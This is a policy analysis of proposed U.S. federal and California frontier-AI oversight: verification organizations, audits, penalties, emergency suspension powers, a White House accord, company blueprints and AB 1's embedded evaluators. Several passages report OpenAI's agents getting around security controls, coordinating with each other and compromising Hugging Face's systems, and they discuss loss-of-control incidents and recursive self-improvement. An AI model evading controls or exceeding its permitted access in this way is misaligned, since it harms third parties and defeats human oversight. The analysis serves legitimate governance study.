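| March 15 | Deadline, after 14 days, for the developer to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do |
| March 22 | Deadline, 7 days after the IVO receives that response on March 15, for its signed opinion on whether the response is adequate |
| March 31 | Deadline, 30 days after the developer received the report, for its post-assessment report to the Under Secretary and for publishing the redacted assessment |

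The post-assessment report must include the IVO's opinion and a summary of its main findings. The company cannot keep the weakness from Commerce in the meantime, because the Under Secretary has had the IVO's report since March 1.

If the developer sends its response to the IVO on March 25, ten days late, the maximum penalty is $10 million, because each day counts as a separate violation worth up to $1 million. The IVO would then have until April 1 to give its opinion. If it took the full week, the developer could not file a complete report with Commerce by the March 31 deadline, and one day's delay there could add another $1 million. Even $11 million is only about 0.2 percent of the lowest revenue a very large developer could have earned over three years.

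The bill penalizes a late response more clearly than an inadequate one. Suppose the company replies on March 15 that it will log everything but will not let the executive act without the head of research. On March 22 the IVO calls this response inadequate, and on March 31 the company forwards that opinion to Commerce as required. The company has met every deadline, and the bill's list of violations does not include rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary must write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the civil penalty covers breaches of particular parts of the statute and does not mention those rules.

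Public pressure would be weaker than it first appears. The company has to publish the assessment, with redactions, but not its own response or the IVO's opinion of that response. Outsiders could learn that the IVO had recommended a stronger executive, and customers might reasonably assume that the company had accepted the advice.

A developer that promised to make the changes and then did not would face further scrutiny. The IVO would have to send a supplemental report to the developer and Commerce within seven days of concluding that an earlier representation was no longer accurate. The developer would have seven days to respond to the IVO, which would then have seven days to give its opinion, and the developer would have to answer Commerce within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check whether the developer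 had made the changes.

### Independence and immunity

Applicants for an IVO license would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would set rules on conflicts of interest, and IVOs would have to report their funding sources and check their staff for conflicts. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

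The developer would still choose its IVO and presumably pay it. IVOs would have very few potential clients. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and only some of those would qualify as very large. Losing one client could cost an IVO a third of its income. The bill does not stop a developer from changing IVOs after a harsh report, although the Under Secretary might limit this in her rules on conflicts of interest.

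The licensing rules give IVOs a reason to be strict anyway. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard. The IVO can keep its license only if it shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to apply the remedy was to blame. This is sensible, though it may encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing many minor concerns, among which a serious one could get lost.

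An IVO would face almost no penalty other than losing its license. The bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over losses from the catastrophic risks of models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury, but not property loss, caused by an IVO's willful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's rules could not be found to have committed willful misconduct.

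There is a reasonable case for some protection, since a small organization could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar claim, and the most careful experts might stay out of the business without immunity. But the immunity covers carelessness and even recklessness, and the bill sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misrepresents something in a report. A cap on damages would have protected honest IVOs while leaving some remedy for people hurt by a careless one. Only licensed IVOs get the immunity, so an unlicensed firm that did the simpler compliance audit would still face ordinary liability.

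### The power to suspend a model

An IVO that determines a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Compliance auditors have no such duty. The Secretary could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's development, release or internal use of the model, with or without a referral.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order. Unless the danger was too urgent, the Secretary would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. The company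 could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise.

The Act loosely defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, the phrase could cover any substantial risk that exists today, even if the disaster might be years away. A court would probably read it more narrowly, but a developer facing a suspension would not want to rely on that.

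The bill's only penalties that can reach individuals are for violating emergency orders. Anyone who willfully violates an emergency order, or willfully directs someone else to violate it, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A civil penalty of up to $10 million a day also applies to the company and to others who knowingly join it in breaking the order, which may include executives.

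If the Secretary orders the company to stop using its research model, and the head of research tells his team to keep it running until they finish a project, the head of research could go to prison, but the executive in charge of the framework could not if she knew nothing about his instruction. Neither would have faced any personal penalty under the bill for ignoring the IVO's warning in March, or for skipping the tests that might have revealed the danger earlier.

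### From the June draft to the July bill

In June, Obernolte and Trahan had published a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered cybersecurity, the workforce, education and research. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced an extensively revised version of the frontier provisions as a separate bill.

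Under the draft, a single licensed IVO would have reviewed each large developer every six months, checking its compliance and judging whether its safeguards were adequate. FPF notes that the IVO's report would also have covered internal controls. The July bill gave the compliance check to an ordinary auditor and kept the IVO for the very largest companies. This change spares smaller developers the more intrusive review and allows the basic audit to start before Commerce has licensed any IVOs. But a large developer just below the top tier would lose outside review of whether its plan was adequate.

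| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Computing threshold and over $50 million in revenue | Computing threshold only |
| Outside review | One IVO for every large developer, every six months | Annual audit for large developers; IVO as well for very large ones |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Supervisor | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New Under Secretary of Commerce |
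| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Preemption | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date |

FPF found that the June draft would have barred retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI laws. The July bill drops that protection, which is hard to explain. It would let anyone, including an employee, report a critical safety incident to Commerce confidentially, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee it identified as the source. An executive whom the company had overruled would have particular reason to want the protection restored.

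### What the states could still require

Preemption was already a sensitive subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to FPF. The June draft was narrower, but it would still have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed a California law on publishing summaries of training data among the laws that would be displaced, and described the three frontier safety laws as "federalized". *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, also concludes that the wording could displace all three.

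The July bill instead bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and assessments, or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. California's law on training data would probably survive, unless a court linked the summaries it requires to catastrophic risk.

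The change matters a good deal for executive accountability. The June draft would have blocked a state law requiring developers to put a senior person in charge before training, because such a law plainly regulates model development. Under the July bill, a state could argue that the law is still allowed because it doesn't require disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. The same argument might protect a law that fines executives personally for ignoring the framework. It would be weaker for a law requiring an officer to send the state a certification, which is a form of disclosure, and it would fail for a state audit of whether the executive had real authority.

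The word "new" could also cause years of litigation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill, describes the clause as stopping states from passing new laws, while Trahan's office lists the three existing state laws as targets. The clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such requirements, which favors that reading. The sponsors could settle the question by naming the three laws in the text.

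The FRONTIER Act's preemption of state incident-reporting rules is much broader than the federal reporting duties. It covers safety and security incidents involving any "AI model" and protects anyone who builds or trains one. A state could not require a small company to report the theft of a specialized biology model trained below the federal threshold, and the Act would not require it either.

The bill would preempt state laws before some of its own requirements take effect. If it became law on July 1, 2027, preemption would apply immediately because the bill sets no later date for it, and California could no longer enforce the disclosure duties in SB 53. The federal duty to publish and follow a framework would not start until July 1, 2028. Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, would never take place, and federal audits might not begin until six months later. The AI Verification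 and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, wants Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Such a provision would be easy to write and would add little burden for developers, since they already comply with the state laws.

The Act also has no clause that would restore the state laws if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, for example as a violation of companies' free speech. Developers could then be subject to neither set of rules.

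### Support and objections

Despite these problems, many people who work on AI safety like the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a statement collected by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, though he added that it had flaws and would be hard to pass. Encode AI's Nathan Calvin considered it meaningfully better than the June draft but said that important issues remained. Because Trahan's office chose the statements, they are better evidence of how far the sponsors satisfied their earlier critics than of opinion in general.

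The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for leaving today's technical standards out of the statute, much as defenders of the state laws do. But this would leave most of the difficult decisions to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, write the licensing rules, define which changes to a model are substantial, and open confidential channels for reports.

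The bill gives the official in charge of implementing it very little to work with. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill mentions her position almost in passing, in its list of definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint her, with no fixed term, and the bill provides no budget apart from registration fees that cover the cost of registration. Company audits could work under a weak supervisor for a year or two, but the second review could not start without a working office, so this seems the most serious practical objection.

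OpenAI endorsed "parts of" the bill on September 15. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, supported the independent audit requirement at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had already endorsed a mandate for outside assessment in Illinois, but this was the first federal one it had backed. A company that expects to be audited anyway has reason to prefer one national audit to several state ones. Lehane's support for audits does not commit OpenAI to supporting the Secretary's power to suspend its models, which could cost it far more than audits would.

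### Progress in Congress

The bill has six sponsors, three from each party, and remains with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan. In August one of the sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September. After OpenAI's models attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

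Committee approval might not have helped much. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Because the July bill will lapse in January, its sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce the updated version in the next Congress.

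## Federal alternatives in late 2026: a White House pledge, a Senate draft and company proposals

While the FRONTIER Act was in committee, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a short voluntary agreement on September 29, 2026, about how the companies would check their frontier models. Senators were discussing a legal duty of care that month, and several companies were promoting federal rules they had drafted themselves. We can compare these proposals by who inside the company is responsible, when the duties begin, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach.

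### The White House accord

The document goes by two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" the same day.) Five chief executives signed it: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's signatory was its president, Greg Brockman. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

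1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
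4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The second layer is an internal audit function, which neither the three state laws nor the FRONTIER Act expressly requires. The duties also start early because the controls must operate during training.

The accord puts teams and a committee in charge, but no named executive. If a company skips a promised test for biological weapons risks, the internal team and the external auditor should both notice, and the board committee should make sure the company runs it. But independent directors have other jobs and may meet only a few times a year. If the testers want to delay a launch that is days away and the product team refuses, the four layers do not specify who decides.

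The reporting line to the board could still matter a good deal. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the employees who gave those warnings had also reported to a board committee, the executives could not so easily have ended the matter by ignoring them.

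### What the signatures commit the companies to

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A company that ignored the accord would face no penalty under it.

The signatures may have an indirect legal effect. A company that falsely told the public it had hired an independent auditor could face a deception claim, and the listed companies could face one from their shareholders. In each case the offense would be the false statement, not the missing audit. If a company copied the pledge into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, California could penalize it for breaking the pledge, but the accord does not require companies to copy it.

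At first the pledge also had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team; hire an external auditor; announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
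| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The sequence is a little odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to apply. The companies set no deadline for auditors to finish, their list does not include publishing the findings, and the board meeting is only an aim.

The companies also choose their own auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, an essay whose headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but Illinois's binding law also left the question open.

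The government's task force could at least ask what happened to each promise. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helps lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so its chairman's presence may make the companies more careful about what they say they have done. But when Trump told reporters which agencies would deal with misuse of the models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and left out the FTC.

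### The Senate talks on a duty of care

Two weeks before the signing, Senate negotiators were debating a bill that would make companies show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. The Commerce Secretary could request this proof, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist quoted in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The Senate proposal would go further than the accord, and in one respect further than the state laws. Someone who sues over carelessness normally has to prove it, and can usually sue only after an injury. Under the proposal, the company would have to show that it had been careful, possibly before anything went wrong. Following its own framework would not necessarily be enough. If the framework required only a short staff questionnaire about weapons risks, the Secretary could ask why the company thought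 that was reasonable.

Under the reported idea, a company would have to provide proof only if the Secretary requested it, so the power would do little under a Secretary who never used it. An annual audit takes place whether or not officials are interested. The idea also lets the company decide who prepares the proof. Senators could improve it with a small change by requiring a senior officer to sign the company's response, as SB 1047 would have done for its statement of compliance. The report of the talks leaves open when the duty would begin and what the penalty for a breach would be, and both matter more than the phrase "duty of care".

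A separate Senate bill would have made review of frontier models mandatory, but one senator's objection blocked it. A single senator can normally block a bill only when its supporters try to pass it by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, so the objection is poor evidence of how many senators oppose mandatory review.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI had published its own plan on June 2. Under the company's "reverse federalism," Congress would adopt what the three state laws have in common and then displace state laws on the same risks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology, reviews the plan provision by provision.

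Under the blueprint, a large developer would hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, including its "internal controls, and governance structures". The minimum requirements for companies do not include a responsible officer or an internal audit function. As in Illinois, an auditor could find that nobody was in charge even though the company had broken no rule.

The blueprint would add a government test before a model's public release, once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could run one. CAISI could recommend safeguards for the model but could not block its release. If CAISI found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer could still release the model as long as it published the finding and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without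 penalty.

Khan objects that this rule binds companies least when CAISI is most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That seems right, because a short delay costs a company some revenue, whereas a penalty imposed after a catastrophe cannot undo the harm. OpenAI would withhold a veto so that the country does not depend on a "single institutional gatekeeper", but that concern better supports having several evaluators than letting a company overrule all of them.

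Most of these duties would begin at release, but the blueprint also proposes that CAISI-certified organizations periodically assess the security of models and their use inside the company. It is vaguest about what happens when a company breaches its duties. It calls for "enforceable consequences" and no blanket protection from liability, but Khan notes that it does not specify the standard of care, who could sue, or whether compliance would be a defense.

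She also questions whether the country needs private assessors at all. They make sense when there are too many assessments for the government to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors would not depend on those companies for their income.

Evaluators might instead depend on politicians, and one who worries about displeasing the White House is no more independent than one who worries about losing a client. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the federal center for AI safety to report informally to one of its offices. The center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

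### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic published a framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's system, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was lobbying for a bill along these lines. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* summarizes the reported terms. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a company and its models. The company could pay the evaluator only if the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence.

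Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. These figures are close to those in SB 53, but California uses them to define the risks a company must plan for, not to limit when the government may act. Officials would have to judge the danger before release, when the evidence is weakest, and a company would have many grounds to contest their decision.

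The reported terms cover outside evaluators and the government's powers, but do not require a responsible officer or internal audits. A power to block releases makes both less necessary, since the company cannot release a model that fails evaluation. But that power would not cover models the company uses only internally, unless the bill treats internal use as a release.

Google has also published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, followed in December with *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, along with internal evaluation and assessment by qualified third parties.

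### The ARI framework

The advocacy group ARI, which had criticized using SB 53 as a federal standard, published its own proposal in August. It is the only one of these proposals that clearly requires a responsible person. Each developer "must name an officer responsible for the framework's maintenance and implementation". ARI does not specify what the officer could stop or any penalty for the officer if the company broke its framework, and it does not require an internal audit function.

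The framework would apply to companies that have started training a model using more than 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It treats internal use as deployment, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by not releasing a model.

Government examiners would check both whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework met federal minimum standards. ARI bases them on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision teams at the largest banks. One group would test the models and another would inspect the company's practices because, as ARI points out, an inspection can show that a test never took place, which is the problem with the skipped weapons test.

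Private verifiers could take part later, but only to check compliance and only after officials certified that enough qualified ones existed. When they first joined, the government and a verifier chosen by the company would both examine each company. Eventually the government would assign a second verifier, while still conducting a share of the examinations itself. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could rely too heavily on one client, and verifiers would rotate. These rules guard against developers replacing a strict auditor much better than the Illinois law or the FRONTIER Act does.

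Breaches would carry statutory penalties. In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt training, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. ARI claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, companies might well prefer the proposal, because it would put the government's power in writing and give a court a role.

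The drawback of ARI's plan is the large public body it requires. That body would need examiners from the first day who understand frontier models and will work for government pay. The plan proposes special hiring authority and dedicated funding, but Congress would have to provide both.

| | Responsible officer | Internal audit | Duties begin | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
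| White House accord | None named; board committee oversees | Yes | During training | Auditor the company hires | No penalty |
| Senate talks | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Commerce Secretary, on request | Not reported |
| OpenAI | Not in minimum requirements | Not in minimum requirements | Mostly at release | Annual auditor; CAISI | Unspecified "consequences" |
| Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | By release at the latest | Evaluator registered with Commerce | Government can block a release |
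| ARI | Named officer | None required | Once training starts | Government, later with private verifiers | Penalties; emergency halt |

### Are the companies writing their own rules?

Three of the accord's six signatories have drafted federal legislation or a blueprint for it. Anthropic promised its proposals "substantial financial backing" in *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026), the essay that accompanied its June framework. Critics see an obvious conflict of interest. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

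Khan makes a subtler version of the charge. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the companies on methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, using measurements the companies supply. She argues that even a neutral law that rested on such benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime", because the benchmarks determine what counts as dangerous.

The companies can fairly reply that they have most of the expertise. Anthropic's essay notes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. OpenAI's blueprint says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, and Microsoft wants governments to use industry's knowledge while keeping authority over the requirements. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable, but she wants published methods, independent validation, and a public body with the final say over the text. ARI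 also distinguishes between industry giving input and industry writing the text.

The proposals differ widely by that test. Anthropic's draft would let the government stop the company from selling its product, which is hard to describe as self-regulation, even if the company chose the threshold. The accord does worst because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, so the same six companies could write the standards, hire the auditors and decide what to publish.

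Trump defended this approach by saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into, but the accord itself relies on outside auditors, who would have to do that. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, defends the accord more carefully for the libertarian Cato Institute, calling it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation while acknowledging that it leaves questions unanswered.

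Zuckerberg and Amodei answered that the accord was only "a start". The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But Trump still opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus in Congress as "elusive", so the companies may work under the voluntary version for some time.

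## California's AB 1: state-assigned evaluators inside the companies

California's AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers, whereas under the White House accord each company hires its own auditor. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on December 7, 2026, the first day of a legislative session that will not begin in earnest until January 4. AB 1 would amend SB 53, which has no audit requirement, and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act.

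### The incidents and the state report

The main reason for the bill is the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure, the lawyer Goli Mahdavi told Newsweek. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack to the state. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's official summary of the bill, says that much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports. A company that reports voluntarily chooses when to report and what to leave out. In their study of SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents of this kind to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve.

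Newsom responded in September with an executive order that revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order led to a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency released on November 18. Its outside advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

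Besides baseline standards and mandatory outside oversight, the report recommends that developers have verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), which the Governor of California describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report for including a "ban" on RSI, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The power that the governor's office describes is more flexible than a ban, because officials could set the cap high, low or not at all.

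AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra instead promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Mowshowitz sees AB 1 and a companion bill, SB 27, as the way to carry out the report's recommendations, and thinks they go further in places.

### More companies and earlier assessments

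AB 1 would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Ten thousand chips that would need 116 days to reach the current threshold would reach the new one in less than twelve. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would bring more companies and model development under the state's rules.

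The heaviest duties would apply only to large frontier developers, which AB 1 defines as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Using spending instead of revenue would cover heavily funded laboratories with little revenue, but it would also make the definition depend more on accounting, because a company would have to decide which salaries and computing bills count as "frontier" research.

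AB 1 would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them. SB 53 already requires a large developer's framework to cover internal use, but the company decides what to promise. If it promised a biological weapons test only before public release, it could let its own researchers use the untested model for months. AB 1 would make the assessment a legal duty whatever the company's framework promised. Newsweek describes a duty to "assess and address" severe threats, so recording a danger would not be enough.

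The bill also treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a catastrophic risk, according to Mowshowitz. This fits with assessing models before release, because a company would use a model to build its successor internally, perhaps long before any customer saw either one, and an assessment only at release would come too late.

The duty's effect depends on what counts as an assessment. Unless the law or a regulator set a minimum, a company could have staff fill in the short questionnaire about weapons risks and call that an assessment. Bauer-Kahan promises "substantive requirements", and the state report recommends that the government set baseline standards. The law also has to define where internal use begins, since the company must run the model to test it. SB 1047 dealt with this by exempting training and evaluation.

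| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million in the preceding year | Over $100 million a year in frontier AI research spending |
| Internal use | Company's framework must cover it | Assessment of catastrophic risk beforehand |
| Outside checks | None required | State-assigned evaluators at large developers |
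| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours; one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Emergency powers | None | Cal OES can issue emergency orders |

AB 1 would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's loss-of-control incidents. It would also shorten reporting deadlines. With 15 days to report, a company can pass the question from its engineers to its lawyers to its chief executive, but with one hour, it must decide in advance who can make the report and ensure that person is reachable at all times. The first reports will often be incomplete or wrong, but officials trying to contain an incident need information early more than they need it polished.

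### How an embedded evaluator differs from an annual auditor

Suppose a large developer plans to run a biological weapons test on a new model in February and start using the model internally on March 1. The testers fall behind, and the product team wants to go ahead anyway. In Illinois, the auditor might discover the missing test the following January, after the company's researchers had used the model for most of a year, and describe it in a report that the public would see even later.

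An embedded evaluator could learn in February that the test was late. She could ask the testers how long they needed, ask the product team whether it knew about the delay, and alert the state before March 1. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, the evaluators provide independent oversight and Cal OES can issue orders, so Cal OES might be able to stop the launch, but the evaluator probably could not.

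Continuous presence also makes it harder for a company to prepare for an inspection. A company that expects an auditor every January can tidy its records in December, but it can't easily do this for an evaluator who attends the weekly launch meeting. An evaluator who has watched several launches will also know when one is unusual.

The disadvantage is that an evaluator who works alongside the developer's staff for years may come to see things as they do, because she will get to know them, rely on them for explanations and perhaps hope to work for the developer. Rotating the evaluators, as ARI proposes for private verifiers, would reduce this risk. An annual auditor visits for a shorter time and can more easily stay independent. There is a good case for having both, with the auditor also checking for what the evaluator missed.

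### Assignment, pay, access and protection

AB 1 would have the state assign the evaluators. This is its clearest improvement on the Illinois audit and the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer could replace a strict reviewer with a milder one. Evaluators whom the company did not choose have less reason to please it, but they could feel more pressure to please the officials who assigned them. The law should therefore also protect them from removal for unwelcome conclusions.

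Bauer-Kahan's summary does not specify who would pay the evaluators. If the state assigns them, it matters less whether the company pays them, as long as the company cannot withhold or increase the payment. New York already charges developers a fee for the office that supervises them, and California could pay the evaluators from a similar fee.

The summary also leaves open what evaluators could see. Evaluators based at a company could do little if they could not attend launch meetings, read test results or interview staff without a manager present. To oversee internal use, they would need records of what unreleased models did on the company's systems. They would not normally need a copy of the weights, and the fewer people who can copy the weights the better.

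SB 53's whistleblower provisions also do not protect a state-assigned evaluator, since she is not the developer's employee. AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections, though Bauer-Kahan's summary does not specify for whom. At a minimum, a developer should not be able to bar an evaluator from the building after she reports a problem.

California would also have to find the evaluators. A lower computing threshold and a $100 million spending test would increase the number of companies that needed an evaluator. The state could use the organizations it will certify under SB 813 or the auditors who register under AB 1405, but that registry does not have to open until 2029. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of relying on evaluators.

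### Senior officers, internal controls and contractors

Bauer-Kahan's summary does not mention a responsible officer, internal controls or contractors. The bill may still cover them, since a short summary can leave out clauses and Mowshowitz's outline of the bill includes a separate section on ensuring compliance. But AB 1's sponsors present the evaluators and the emergency orders, not executive accountability, as main features of the bill.

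If the bill doesn't change SB 53's wording on "internal governance practices", a developer could still describe a committee that meets regularly and put no individual in charge. The evaluator who learned in February that the weapons test was late would then have to find out whom to ask. The testers might send her to the product team, which might send her to the committee, which does not meet until March 10.

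Embedded evaluators would therefore work better if the company also had a designated executive. The evaluator could warn the executive as soon as she saw a problem, and the executive could not later claim to have been unaware of it. The evaluator would also be well placed to judge whether the executive had real authority, because she would see who prevailed in internal disagreements. Legislators could secure both advantages by requiring each large developer to put a senior person in charge and asking the evaluator to report on that person's "designation and empowerment", a phrase Illinois adopted from SB 1047.

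The law needs a separate provision for contractors, because an evaluator who works at the developer's headquarters cannot see what happens at an outside firm that stores the weights or a consultancy that runs the biological tests. The law could give evaluators a right of access to contractors' records, or require developers to write that right into their contracts.

### Emergency orders and the start of training

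AB 1 would let Cal OES issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. Cal OES could use these orders to contain a critical safety incident or to disclose information about one, according to Bauer-Kahan's summary.

A state order to halt training would be new in California. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, but it would have left the decision to them unless the Attorney General persuaded a court to intervene. Halting training is less disruptive than suspending a released model, which would interrupt the work of every customer who relied on it. A developer can usually resume a suspended run from a saved copy, though it loses time and leaves expensive chips idle.

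Cal OES would have less power before training begins. Training can be suspended only once it is under way, and neither account of the bill describes a license or permission that a developer would need to start. Cal OES might argue that an incident involving an existing model justified delaying its successor, for example because both would use the same faulty containment system. A developer would probably challenge such an order in court, and the outcome would depend on how closely the statute ties the order to the incident.

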